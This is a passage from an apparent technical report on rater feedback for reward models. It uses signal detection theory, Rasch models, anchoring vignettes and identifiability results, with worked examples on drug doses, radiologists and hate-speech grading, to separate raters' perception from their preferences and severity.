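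The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that perception and preference may be inseparable in some cases. Raters may have no settled preference on close calls, their values may affect what they believe an answer says on divisive topics, and describing an answer with a word such as "harmful" may depend on evaluating it. But the wrong dose is an error whatever the rater values, even if a rater who likes confident answers may be slower to suspect it.

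## What choices alone cannot reveal, and which extra measurements help

Even when a rater's perception and priorities are distinct, their choices may not show which one was responsible. In the two-stage picture, a choice depends on the perceived difference multiplied by the weight the rater gives it, so a large weight on a barely noticed difference can have the same effect as a small weight on an obvious one.

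### Two raters who make the same choices

In the medicine example, suppose that brevity favours A by 1.0 and that the full difference in accuracy, which favours B, is also 1. Let w be the weight a rater gives accuracy and d the fraction of the accuracy difference that the rater perceives. Then

P(choice of A) = σ(1.0 − w × d).

Rater 1 cares a lot about accuracy (w = 2) but has only a faint suspicion about the dose (d = 0.2). Rater 2 sees the error clearly (d = 1) but gives accuracy little weight (w = 0.4). The product w × d is 0.4 for both, which leaves A ahead by 0.6, so both raters choose B 35% of the time.

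Now someone points out the error. Rater 1's d rises to 1, the gap becomes 1.0 − 2 = −1, and she chooses B 73% of the time. Rater 2 already knew, so he still chooses B 35% of the time.

More choices of the same kind would not distinguish these raters, because doubling w and halving d leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A researcher who assumes that everyone perceives the full difference will estimate an accuracy weight of 0.4 for both, and wrongly conclude that rater 1 cares more about brevity than accuracy.

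*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a similar result for reward models. The log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where Δ is how much better one answer would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the rater gives the difference, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the familiar format. Choices alone do not determine these three quantities without further assumptions. A near-even split may mean that two answers are close in value, or that a large difference is hard to see, and a Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better also grows with 1/β², so raters who perceive a fifth of the difference must supply 25 times as many labels as raters who perceive all of it.

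Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose response A is better than B and B is better than C, but C's flaw is much easier to see beside B than beside A. Raters compare each pair 100 times. A beats both B and C by 52 to 48, while B beats C by 62 to 38. The majority picks the better response in every pair, but B has 110 wins in total and A has 104. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks by total wins, so it puts B first.

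Xing found that votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, had more inconsistency of this kind than chance would explain. Uneven attention could have caused it, but so could differences in taste between voters.

### Any behaviour fits any preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, and call this behaviour π. The observer tries to explain π with a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns R into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The pair explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

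They prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R, because a planner can produce π whatever R is. For example, a rater who always picks A may want A and choose well, want B and reliably choose wrongly, or want neither and pick A from habit.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that preferring shorter programs does not help identify what a person wants. Reversing both the person's wants and the planner that turns them into choices adds almost nothing to the program, so "wants A and does her best" is about as simple as "wants B and does her worst". An explanation on which people want exactly what they do, and never make mistakes, is about as simple as any. A realistic account is probably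 longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is, though they argue for this without proving it.

The medical example shows that ordinary explanations are hard to tell apart, because both raters are believable and follow the same formula. The theorem alone does not show this, because it allows absurd planners. It is more useful for showing that extra observations always need an accompanying assumption. Survey answers, for example, are behaviour too, and some planner could make a person answer every question insincerely. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary assumptions "normative" because observation alone cannot supply them, but they see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few will be enough.

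### What modest assumptions restore

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tries to find such assumptions. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes will not infer that the student enjoys losing sleep.

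One approach assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out that the person wants the opposite of what their choices suggest and always fails to get it, so the approach also assumes either that the person is reasonably good at the tasks or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of them. In the second case, the observer can learn the person's biases from the tasks where the wants are known and correct for them in the others.

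These assumptions avoid the impossibility result, but they had mixed success in practice. Shah and colleagues simulated biased agents moving around a small grid. Learning an agent's biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that modeled the agent's planning introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

People's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they make known mistakes than when they act flawlessly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a sensible person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie near it, so their path doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist reveals this preference by taking the risk and heading for the larger reward. Observers learn less when they assume little about the mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well. If an observer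 assumes only that these people's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, their behaviour reveals the best action in each situation but not how they rank the other actions.

A developer can also leave the ambiguity unresolved. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) starts from all the rewards that fit the feedback instead of requiring a single one. A short answer with the right dose would suit both raters, whichever explanation of their choices is correct.

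### Measurements that separate the two raters

The table shows roughly what five extra measurements would find.

| Extra measurement | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again | Chooses B 35% of the time | Chooses B 35% of the time |
| Ask whether A's dose is wrong | Often misses the error | Says that it is wrong |
| Ask how much more accurate B is | A little | A lot |
| Ask how similar A is to a copy with the dose corrected | Almost identical | Clearly different |
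| Point out the error and ask again | Chooses B 73% of the time | Chooses B 35% of the time |

Repeating a comparison isolates occasion noise, but it cannot distinguish these two raters, because each would contradict themselves 46% of the time. It requires one more judgment per repeated item and assumes that raters have forgotten their earlier answer. A repeat ten minutes later would also miss slow changes in a rater's state, such as those Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect.

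Items with known answers isolate a rater's ability to notice errors. The developer plants a wrong dose in some answers and asks whether each answer contains a mistake, so taste should play little part. This is close to the case in which Shah and colleagues know what a person wants, since a rater who earns a bonus for correct answers presumably wants to be correct. The method assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones, and that raters are no more alert during the test than at other times. Experts have to write or check the items, and a quality such as warmth has no known answer. (The next section uses such items to estimate sensitivity, d′.)

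For qualities without a known answer, the developer can ask raters to compare the outputs on each attribute, as Cao and colleagues do, and collect the overall verdict separately. The attribute ratings estimate d_j, and the developer then estimates the weights from how well those ratings predict the verdict. This assumes that the list of attributes is complete and that raters don't mark their favourite as more accurate only because they like it. If longer answers are usually warmer and nobody asked about warmth, a preference for warmth will look like a preference for length. The method also requires more work from raters, who must answer eleven questions per comparison instead of one if there are ten attributes.

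Asking about accuracy can also make raters look for errors they would otherwise have missed, as may have happened in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Asking for the overall verdict first avoids this, but raters may then adjust their attribute ratings to justify that verdict. Randomly varying the order would at least show how large these effects are.

Economists have long faced the same problem. *Economic Data Engineering* (Caplin, 2016) recounts Block and Marschak's concern in 1960 that both "perceptibility and desirability" might affect choices. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) recommends asking people for their beliefs as probabilities, because many combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choices. In one experiment Caplin describes, investors became more pessimistic after losing money. Without data on their beliefs, their behaviour could have looked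 like a special dislike of losses.

Raters could estimate the chance that an answer would hurt someone before deciding whether to call it harmful. Two raters who give the same estimate but opposite labels probably differ in something other than perceived risk. But people tend to answer 50% too often, which makes a single estimate unreliable.

Similarity judgments avoid asking which answer is better. A rater who says that an answer and its corrected copy are almost identical either missed the change or thought it trivial, so the developer has to assume that similarity reflects what people notice rather than what they care about. The number of judgments also grows quickly, since 20 answers make 190 pairs. A later section explains how to fit these data.

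The most direct way to test whether a particular fact matters to raters who missed it is to explain it to them and have them choose again. If the explanation makes d equal to 1, their new choices determine the weight, w. Rater 1's new gap of −1 implies that w = 2, and her original gap of 0.6 then implies that d was 0.2.

This calculation assumes that the information changes only what the rater perceives. Pointing out an error also suggests that it should matter, so some raters may switch their choice to please the researcher. Others would have switched anyway because their choices are noisy. A control group should therefore judge the pair again after reading an equally prominent but irrelevant fact. The method also works only for errors that somebody has already found.

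Group averages can also mislead. If half of a group resembles rater 1 and half resembles rater 2, the share choosing B rises from 35% to 54%. The same rise would occur if everyone had a moderate weight of about 1.2 and perceived a third of the difference. Telling these cases apart requires several comparisons per person.

### Anchoring vignettes

None of these measurements was designed to account for differences in how raters use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected judgments of aesthetic quality, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Pairwise choices varied less, although some raters never declared a tie and others did so in up to 26% of comparisons.

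*Anchoring vignettes* are short descriptions of fixed cases that everyone rates on the same scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, used them to compare how much say people had in government. They surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Respondents rated their own say on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", then rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say of the five, supports an opposition candidate who is about to win and has promised to fix the problem. Moses, who has the least, cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares and suffers in silence.

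Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their governing party in a free election and Chinese voters had never had that opportunity. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes. When King and colleagues compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the vignette characters, the order of the two countries reversed.

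The simplest correction replaces each respondent's self-rating with its position relative to their ratings of the vignettes. With five vignettes, respondents get a 1 if they rate themselves below Moses, the lowest vignette, a 2 if they tie with him, a 3 if they fall between him and the next person, and so on up to 11 if they rate themselves above Alison, the highest. Someone who rates herself 3 and a vignette 4 may therefore end up below someone who rates himself 2 and the same vignette 1.

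One of the method's two assumptions is *response consistency*, which means that people use the scale the same way when rating themselves as when rating the vignettes. It fails if they set a higher standard for their own lives. This should be less of a problem for AI feedback, where the vignettes and the items of interest can both be chatbot answers.

*Vignette equivalence* is the assumption that everybody perceives the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error. The Chinese result would be less convincing if many Chinese respondents had thought about influence through personal connections while Mexican respondents had thought about elections. The assumption is hard to meet with raters, because differences in perception are part of what the developer wants to find. If one rater knows the safe dose and another does not, their labels for a vignette about dosage will differ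 for reasons other than their thresholds.

Vignettes for raters should state the relevant facts, for example that the recommended dose is twice the safe limit and would make one person in ten ill. If two raters accept those facts but only one ticks "harmful", they probably have different thresholds for harm or mean different things by the word.

King and colleagues usually use five to seven vignettes for each question, which is expensive. To reduce the cost, they give the vignettes to only some respondents and estimate everyone else's thresholds from characteristics such as age and country. This can correct for differences in strictness between countries, but not for an individual who is stricter than their characteristics predict.

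Fixed thresholds also help when a reward model estimates both how good an answer is on average and how much opinions of it vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling every average and every spread leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. It resolves this ambiguity by adding two yes/no labels per answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent.

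Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and 50% of people call an answer excellent. If 84% call it acceptable, the standard deviation equals the distance between the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent". If only 69% do, it is twice that distance. The estimate assumes that everyone shares the same two thresholds, which vignettes could check. It also measures the total spread without separating its causes. The labels in the experiments came from other reward models and AI judges, so it is still unclear how well human labels would work.

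### Testing for different readings of the question

Two groups of raters may differ on one kind of item because they understand the question differently. Educational researchers test for a similar problem, called *differential item functioning*, in which students of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a test question correctly. Researchers match students on their performance on the other questions, then compare the groups on the suspect question. For instance, a mathematics problem about cricket might be harder for students who have never seen the game than for equally able students who have.

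For feedback data, the test would compare raters who judge other answers similarly. Suppose two groups give similar helpfulness scores to recipes, travel plans and computer code, but when an answer consoles someone without offering any information, 70% of the first group call it helpful, compared with 30% of the second. "Helpful" may mean "supportive" to the first group and "informative" to the second. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis because repeated items cannot detect the problem. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will rate the repeated items consistently. The analysis requires several items for each quality and information about who gave each rating.

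It also needs items that both groups understand in the same way, so that matching is fair. King and colleagues point out that the common practice of testing each question against the average of the rest is circular, because each question being tested is also part of the standard for testing the others.

Raters pose a further difficulty because preferences have no equivalent of ability. The two groups could disagree about the consoling answer because they read "helpful" differently or because one group wants consolation more. Telling everyone to judge only how informative the answer is might close the gap in either case, so it wouldn't show which explanation is right. A better follow-up would ask how informative the answer is and, separately, whether the rater would want to receive it. If both groups find it equally uninformative and equally welcome, the gap probably came from different readings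 of "helpful". If one group welcomes it much more, the groups differ in what they want, whether or not they also read "helpful" differently.

### When a rater would accept either answer

A forced choice can also hide that a rater finds more than one label reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, which they later called *rating indeterminacy*, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They distinguish the label a rater gives when forced to choose one from the rater's *response set*, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable.

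Suppose 30% of raters think only "harmful" fits an answer, 40% think only "not harmful" fits, and 30% think either is reasonable. If everyone in the last group picks "not harmful", 30% of the labels will be "harmful". The data would be identical if 30% of raters thought only "harmful" fit and the other 70% thought only "not harmful" fit. But 60% of raters in the first case would accept the label "harmful", compared with 30% in the second, so a filter that blocks whatever most people would accept as harmful should block the answer only in the first case.

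Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the response sets only if every possible set has its own option. For a yes/no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with the extra option was as useful for choosing between AI judges as three ratings without it. The option is easy to add, but it works only if raters don't also use it to mean "I don't know" or to finish sooner.

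An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examined Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Nobody had collected response sets, which record every label a rater would accept, so the analysis varied the assumed share of raters who did not choose "toxic" but would have accepted it. Of five AI judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 best matched human decisions about which comments to remove when that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when it was 30% or more. The ratings do not show which share is right. The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In it, selecting a judge by its agreement with forced choices could lead to performance up to 31% worse than selecting one by response sets.

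Raters may accept both labels for different reasons. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the item lacks context, from vagueness, where the concept itself is poorly defined. A rater might say "maybe" about a dose because the answer doesn't give the patient's age, or because the dose would cause only mild nausea and she isn't sure that counts as harm. Stating the age would settle the first doubt, while the second calls for a clearer definition of "harmful".

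## Signal detection: separating how well raters discriminate from where they draw the line

A developer can plant wrong drug doses in some answers and count how many a rater catches. That count is misleading by itself, because a rater who marks every answer as harmful catches them all. Signal detection theory uses a rater's yes/no labels to measure separately how well she tells harmful answers from harmless ones and how much evidence she needs before she labels an answer harmful.

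### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory treats a rater's evidence that an answer is harmful as a single number. Harmful answers produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies because a dangerous dose may appear in a reassuring sentence and a safe dose may look dangerously large. The evidence therefore forms two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless answers and one for harmful ones. The rater says "harmful" whenever the evidence exceeds her threshold.

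In the simplest version, both curves have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. A rater with a positive c needs more evidence than a neutral rater, and one with a negative c needs less.

Nobody can observe these curves directly, but two percentages are enough to work them out. The hit rate is the share of harmful answers that the rater marks as harmful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that she marks as harmful. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

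d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

z(hits) is how far the threshold lies below the peak for harmful answers, and z(false alarms) is how far it lies below the peak for harmless ones. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the threshold and leaves the distance between the peaks.

Suppose three raters judge the same answers, half of which are harmful:

| Rater | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Share of all answers flagged |
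|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Ben | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Cara | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 50% |

Ben and Cara catch the same share of harmful answers, but Cara also flags 31% of the harmless ones, while Ben flags only 7%. Ben distinguishes harmful from harmless answers as well as Ana does, but he needs more evidence before he calls an answer harmful. Ben would look no better than Cara if we counted only the planted errors each rater caught, and Cara would look the same as Ana if we counted only how often each rater says "harmful".

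If a developer asked Ben to flag more readily, his results could match Ana's. The same request would only give Cara fewer misses and more false alarms. To discriminate better, she needs more time, better information or training. Researchers now also apply the two formulas to AI systems. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to study when language models decide to act, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can be equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones but have very different criteria, and so need different corrections.

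The formulas can give a misleading d′ if the curves have different widths. Suppose the curve for harmful answers is one and a half times as wide as the curve for harmless ones, with peaks 2 units apart. A rater whose threshold is 1 unit above the harmless peak will appear to have a d′ of 1.67. If she moves it up to 2 units, her d′ will appear to rise to 2.0, although her perception hasn't changed. You can't detect this from a single pair of rates. Asking raters how confident they are in each label helps, because each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold and gives another pair of rates.

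### The same values can produce different thresholds

A rater's best threshold depends both on how much they care about harm and on how well they can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. This means c alone does not measure values, and a rater who flags more answers does not necessarily care more about harm.

Suppose Ana and Cara both come to believe that missing a harmful answer is four times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Half the answers are still harmful. Flagging an answer is then worthwhile once the chance of harm passes 20%, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. Both raters want to flag at that point, but the amount of evidence that gets them there differs. Evidence at a distance x above the midpoint is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a harmful answer as from a harmless one. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, so the best threshold is where e^(d′c) = 0.25, or

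c = ln(0.25) / d′.

For Ana this gives c = −0.69. She catches 95% of the harmful answers, raises false alarms on 38% of the harmless ones, and flags about 67% of all answers. For Cara it gives c = −1.39. She catches 97% of the harmful answers, but raises false alarms on 81% of the harmless ones and flags about 89% of all answers. Cara looks far more worried about harm, though the two have identical values. Because she is worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, she has to flag nearly everything to avoid the more serious mistake of missing a harmful one.

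If a developer told Cara to flag only 67% of answers, as Ana does, she would miss 16% of the harmful ones instead of 3%. By the standard both raters accept, her mistakes would be about 23% worse in total.

The 0.25 comes from a formula that *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, uses to calculate the best criterion. In its simplest form, the formula multiplies the ratio of harmless to harmful items by the weight given to a false alarm relative to a miss. The mix of items a rater expects therefore affects her best criterion as much as the weights she gives to the two errors. If only 10% of the answers were harmful, the number would be 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and Ana's best c would be 0.41. She would catch 72% of the harmful answers instead of 95%, even though she cared about them just as much.

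People do adjust their thresholds in this way. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases in distinct cortical areas*, two groups of 43 and 39 people tried to detect very faint touches. When the researchers told them a touch was more likely, the criterion fell by 0.21 in both groups. Raters who believe a batch of answers comes from an unsafe model may similarly flag more of them.

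According to *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, a person has to estimate, perhaps unconsciously, how similar the two kinds of item look, how common each is and what each outcome is worth. People can get any of these estimates wrong. A rater who overestimates her own ability will choose a threshold that suits someone with a higher d′, and will seem to care less about misses than she does.

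### Radiologists and pneumonia

Economists have often assumed that doctors who diagnose a disease more frequently simply prefer to treat more. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) tested this assumption in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, using 4.66 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists had read in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals.

The radiologists saw different patients, so the comparison is fair only if chance decided who saw whom. Each X-ray normally goes to whoever is on call, so the choice of radiologist should be nearly random among patients who arrive at the same place at similar times. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed it often. The main result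 was also stronger in the 44 hospital units where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists.

For each radiologist, Chan and colleagues could measure a diagnosis rate, the share of patients who received a diagnosis of pneumonia, and a miss rate, the share who went home without one and came back with pneumonia within ten days. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of radiologists, diagnosis rates ranged from 8.9% to 12.3% and miss rates from 0.2% to 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If they differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed it more often would miss it less often, so they must also have differed in skill.

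The records don't show false alarms, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. Calculating a radiologist's hit rate therefore requires an estimate of how many patients have the disease. Suppose she diagnoses pneumonia in 9% of patients and misses it in another 1%. If 5.1% of all patients have it, she catches 4.1 of every 5.1 cases, a hit rate of 80%. But the 5.1% is an estimate from a statistical model. Without that model, Chan and colleagues could only place the figure between 1.5% and 7.3%, so her hit rate could be anywhere from 33% to 86% and her d′ from 0.9 to 3.0.

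Some pairs of radiologists can still be ranked without knowing how common pneumonia is, provided that skill runs along a single scale. Three invented colleagues show how:

| Colleague's diagnosis rate | Colleague's miss rate | Compared with the radiologist at 9% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.5% | Less skilled, since a lower threshold alone would have reduced misses |
| 9.2% | 0.3% | More skilled, since 0.2 points of extra diagnoses cannot prevent 0.7 points of misses |
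| 12% | 0.5% | Unclear, since a lower threshold alone could explain it |

This is why Chan and colleagues describe skill and preferences as only "partially identified". To estimate both for every radiologist, they had to assume that the evidence follows bell curves, and that radiologists know their skill and choose the best threshold for their priorities. Skill, measured as the correlation between what a radiologist perceives and the patient's true condition, averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, with a range from 5.6 to 7.9. Less skilled radiologists generally set lower thresholds, as Cara does.

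The researchers then simulated what would happen if one of these differences disappeared:

| Change | Fall in the variation in diagnosis rates | Fall in the variation in miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has average skill | 39% | 78% |
| Everyone has average preferences | 29% | No significant change |

The figures in a column need not add up to 100%, because each simulation removes one difference and leaves the other in place. They also depend on the model, though the finding that skill varies does not. "Skill" includes effort and help from colleagues, and the more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports. "Preferences" include any departure from the best threshold, so a radiologist who misjudges her own ability appears to have unusual preferences. The 29% may therefore reflect such mistakes as well as differences in values.

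In the simulations, giving every radiologist the same threshold made patients worse off overall because it led to more missed cases. Pairing radiologists and combining what they saw closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, assuming the two make independent errors. In *Missed diagnoses*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, Gentzkow explains that some doctors "will diagnose a lot of patients" because they aren't sure. A developer who sees one rater flag far more answers than another should consider whether that rater is also unsure before rewriting the guidelines.

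### Checking raters against known answers

The radiologists' false alarms could not be observed, but some studies can measure both misses and false alarms. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) asked six examiners to judge ultrasound images of 149 growths in a salivary gland. Laboratory tests of the tissue had shown that 47 were malignant. The criterion values below follow from the published hit and false-alarm rates.

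| Examiner | Malignant growths caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 14.7% | 1.64 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 68.1% | 12.7% | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 85.1% | 6.9% | 2.52 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 74.5% | 20.6% | 1.48 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 72.3% | 35.3% | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| 6 | 72.3% | 40.6% | 0.83 | −0.18 |

Examiners 1, 5 and 6 caught exactly the same share of malignant growths, as Ben and Cara did with harmful answers, but had very different false-alarm rates. Even with 149 cases, the estimates for individual examiners are imprecise. Examiner 5's d′ could plausibly be from 0.54 to 1.47, and for several examiners the data are compatible with a neutral criterion. Pillong and colleagues also warn against treating c as a stable trait or as evidence of a clinical preference, since nobody varied the consequences of mistakes or tested the examiners in other settings.

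Facebook researchers proposed using signal detection on the people who decide whether posts break the platform's rules. In *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues describe having an expert in the written policy label some of the same posts, and treating the expert's labels as correct. They then run the formula for the best threshold backwards. If a share p of posts break the rules, a reviewer's labels imply that a miss is

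((1 − p) / p) × e^(−d′c)

times as costly as a false alarm. With half the posts breaking the rules, Ana's criterion of −0.69 and Cara's of −1.39 both give a ratio of 4. If Cara had the same criterion as Ana, her ratio would be only 2. Bakalar and colleagues would compare these ratios for posts by different groups of users, to check whether reviewers treat mistakes about one group as more serious.

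They prefer this to comparing error rates, which depend heavily on easy cases. A group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false-alarm rate no matter how harshly reviewers treat its borderline posts. Easy cases can distort the signal detection estimates too. If posts are either obviously fine, obviously abusive or ambiguous, two bell curves describe them badly and the implied ratio will be wrong.

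The ratio also misses some kinds of bias. A reviewer who doesn't care about mistakes affecting a certain group may rush through its posts, which lowers d′ but leaves the ratio unchanged. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues studied 109 people who labelled misogynistic tweets. Their political leanings and sexist attitudes were related to both their accuracy and how readily they called a tweet hateful. A low d′ can therefore reflect a rater's values, and an unusual criterion can reflect poor perception.

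### Severity on graded scales

Many raters give grades instead of yes/no labels, and a five-point scale has four thresholds instead of one. Educational researchers have long had this problem with examiners who mark essays. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to hate speech. The model describes the choice between one grade, k, and the grade just below it:

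ln (P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the question, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the extra step needed to reach grade k. A severe rater here needs more before she calls a comment hateful. If θ − δ − τ_k is 0.5, a rater with α = 0 chooses the higher of the two grades 62% of the time, and one with α = 1 chooses it 38% of the time.

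Severity shifts a rater's log-odds by the same amount on every comment. A researcher can therefore estimate it by comparing raters who graded the same comments, without knowing the right grades. But the estimate is only relative, because making every rater more severe by 1 would have the same effect on the data as making every comment less hateful by 1.

The data came from 11,143 people who graded 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine AI models on the scale defined by those grades. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did, which means they were less severe on this scale. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe.

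A single severity figure hid variation between questions. Compared with their own overall severity, the models were quicker to apply the general label "hate speech" but generally slower to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models took the extreme questions more literally, which would be a difference in how they read the questions. Asking the questions in reverse order made four of the models significantly more severe, and for one of them it almost halved the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring grades. The new order presumably didn't change the models' values. Severity also varied with the target of the comment. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily.

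The standard model has no equivalent of d′. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) explains that the standard model assumes all raters are equally consistent and each rater's severity stays the same over time. A rater who can't tell mild comments from vicious ones will grade the mild ones too high and the vicious ones too low. These errors may cancel out, so that her severity looks average and the problem doesn't show. Newer versions let raters differ in consistency or change over time, but they need more grades per person to estimate the extra parameters.

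Reward models inherit these differences when developers train them on raw scores. *PEBS* (2026) considers feedback on a scale from 0 to 100, which some raters use quite differently from others. Pooling their scores produces a reward model that fits an average rater, who may not resemble any actual rater. To correct for this, the paper estimates a shift and a stretch for each rater, and pulls these estimates towards the group's average to reduce the effect of noise. But correcting for the stretch can remove real information. A rater whose scores run from 10 to 95 may simply use more of the scale, or may care more than others do about the difference between good and bad answers.

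### Why comparisons largely cancel severity

Severity is one reason to ask raters for comparisons. If a severe rater marks every answer down by α, the difference between her ratings of answers A and B is (θ_A − α) − (θ_B − α) = θ_A − θ_B, which doesn't depend on her severity.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of such comparisons in 1927. Each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the two impressions vary independently and by the same amount, the difference between them has a standard deviation √2 times as large as either one. The chance of picking the better item is therefore the share of a bell curve that lies below d′/√2. Turned around,

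d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices).

A rater with a d′ of 1 picks the better of two answers 76% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2 does so 92% of the time. With neutral thresholds, the same raters would label only 69% and 84% of single answers correctly. Comparisons are easier because the rater has two pieces of evidence instead of one. A Bradley–Terry model gives almost the same probabilities for comparisons, with a score gap of about 1.2 for each unit of d′.

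This d′ measures sensitivity only if one answer is known to be better. When the choice is a matter of taste, 76% means only that a rater picks one answer fairly reliably, which again depends on both what she perceives and how much she cares.

Comparisons also have a threshold, which is a lean towards one position. Suppose a rater picks the first answer 84% of the time when it is better and 31% of the time when it is worse. Treating "picked the first" as a "yes" gives a d′ of [z(84%) − z(31%)] / √2, or about 1.05, and a criterion of −0.25, which means she would pick the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Showing each answer first in half of the comparisons makes this lean nearly harmless, because it helps both answers equally. If a developer always showed its newest model's answer first, the lean would look like an improvement in the model.

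A rater's severity can also affect a comparison if it changes how they judge one attribute before they weigh up the whole answer. Suppose A is more useful than B but slightly riskier. A rater who ignores small risks picks A, while one with a lower threshold for what counts as a risk picks B. Because comparisons otherwise discard severity, they can't show whether either answer is acceptable, so a developer who wants to block harmful answers still has to decide where to draw the line.

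### When the answer key is wrong

Calculating d′ and c requires knowing which items are harmful. Developers often use the majority's label instead, and this can reverse the results.

In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, 20 of the harmful ones contain the coded slur discussed earlier, which most raters miss. The majority therefore labels 80 messages harmful and 120 harmless. Dana, who knows the code, flags 90% of all 100 harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones. Eli, who doesn't know it, flags 90% of the openly harmful messages, but only 10% of the coded ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

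| Rater | d′ against the truth | d′ against the majority's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Eli | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Dana's 18 correct flags on coded messages count as false alarms when scored against the majority's labels. This makes her seem less sensitive than Eli. It also lowers her criterion from 0 to −0.28, so she seems too quick to flag. Labels from the Dawid–Skene method would have the same fault.

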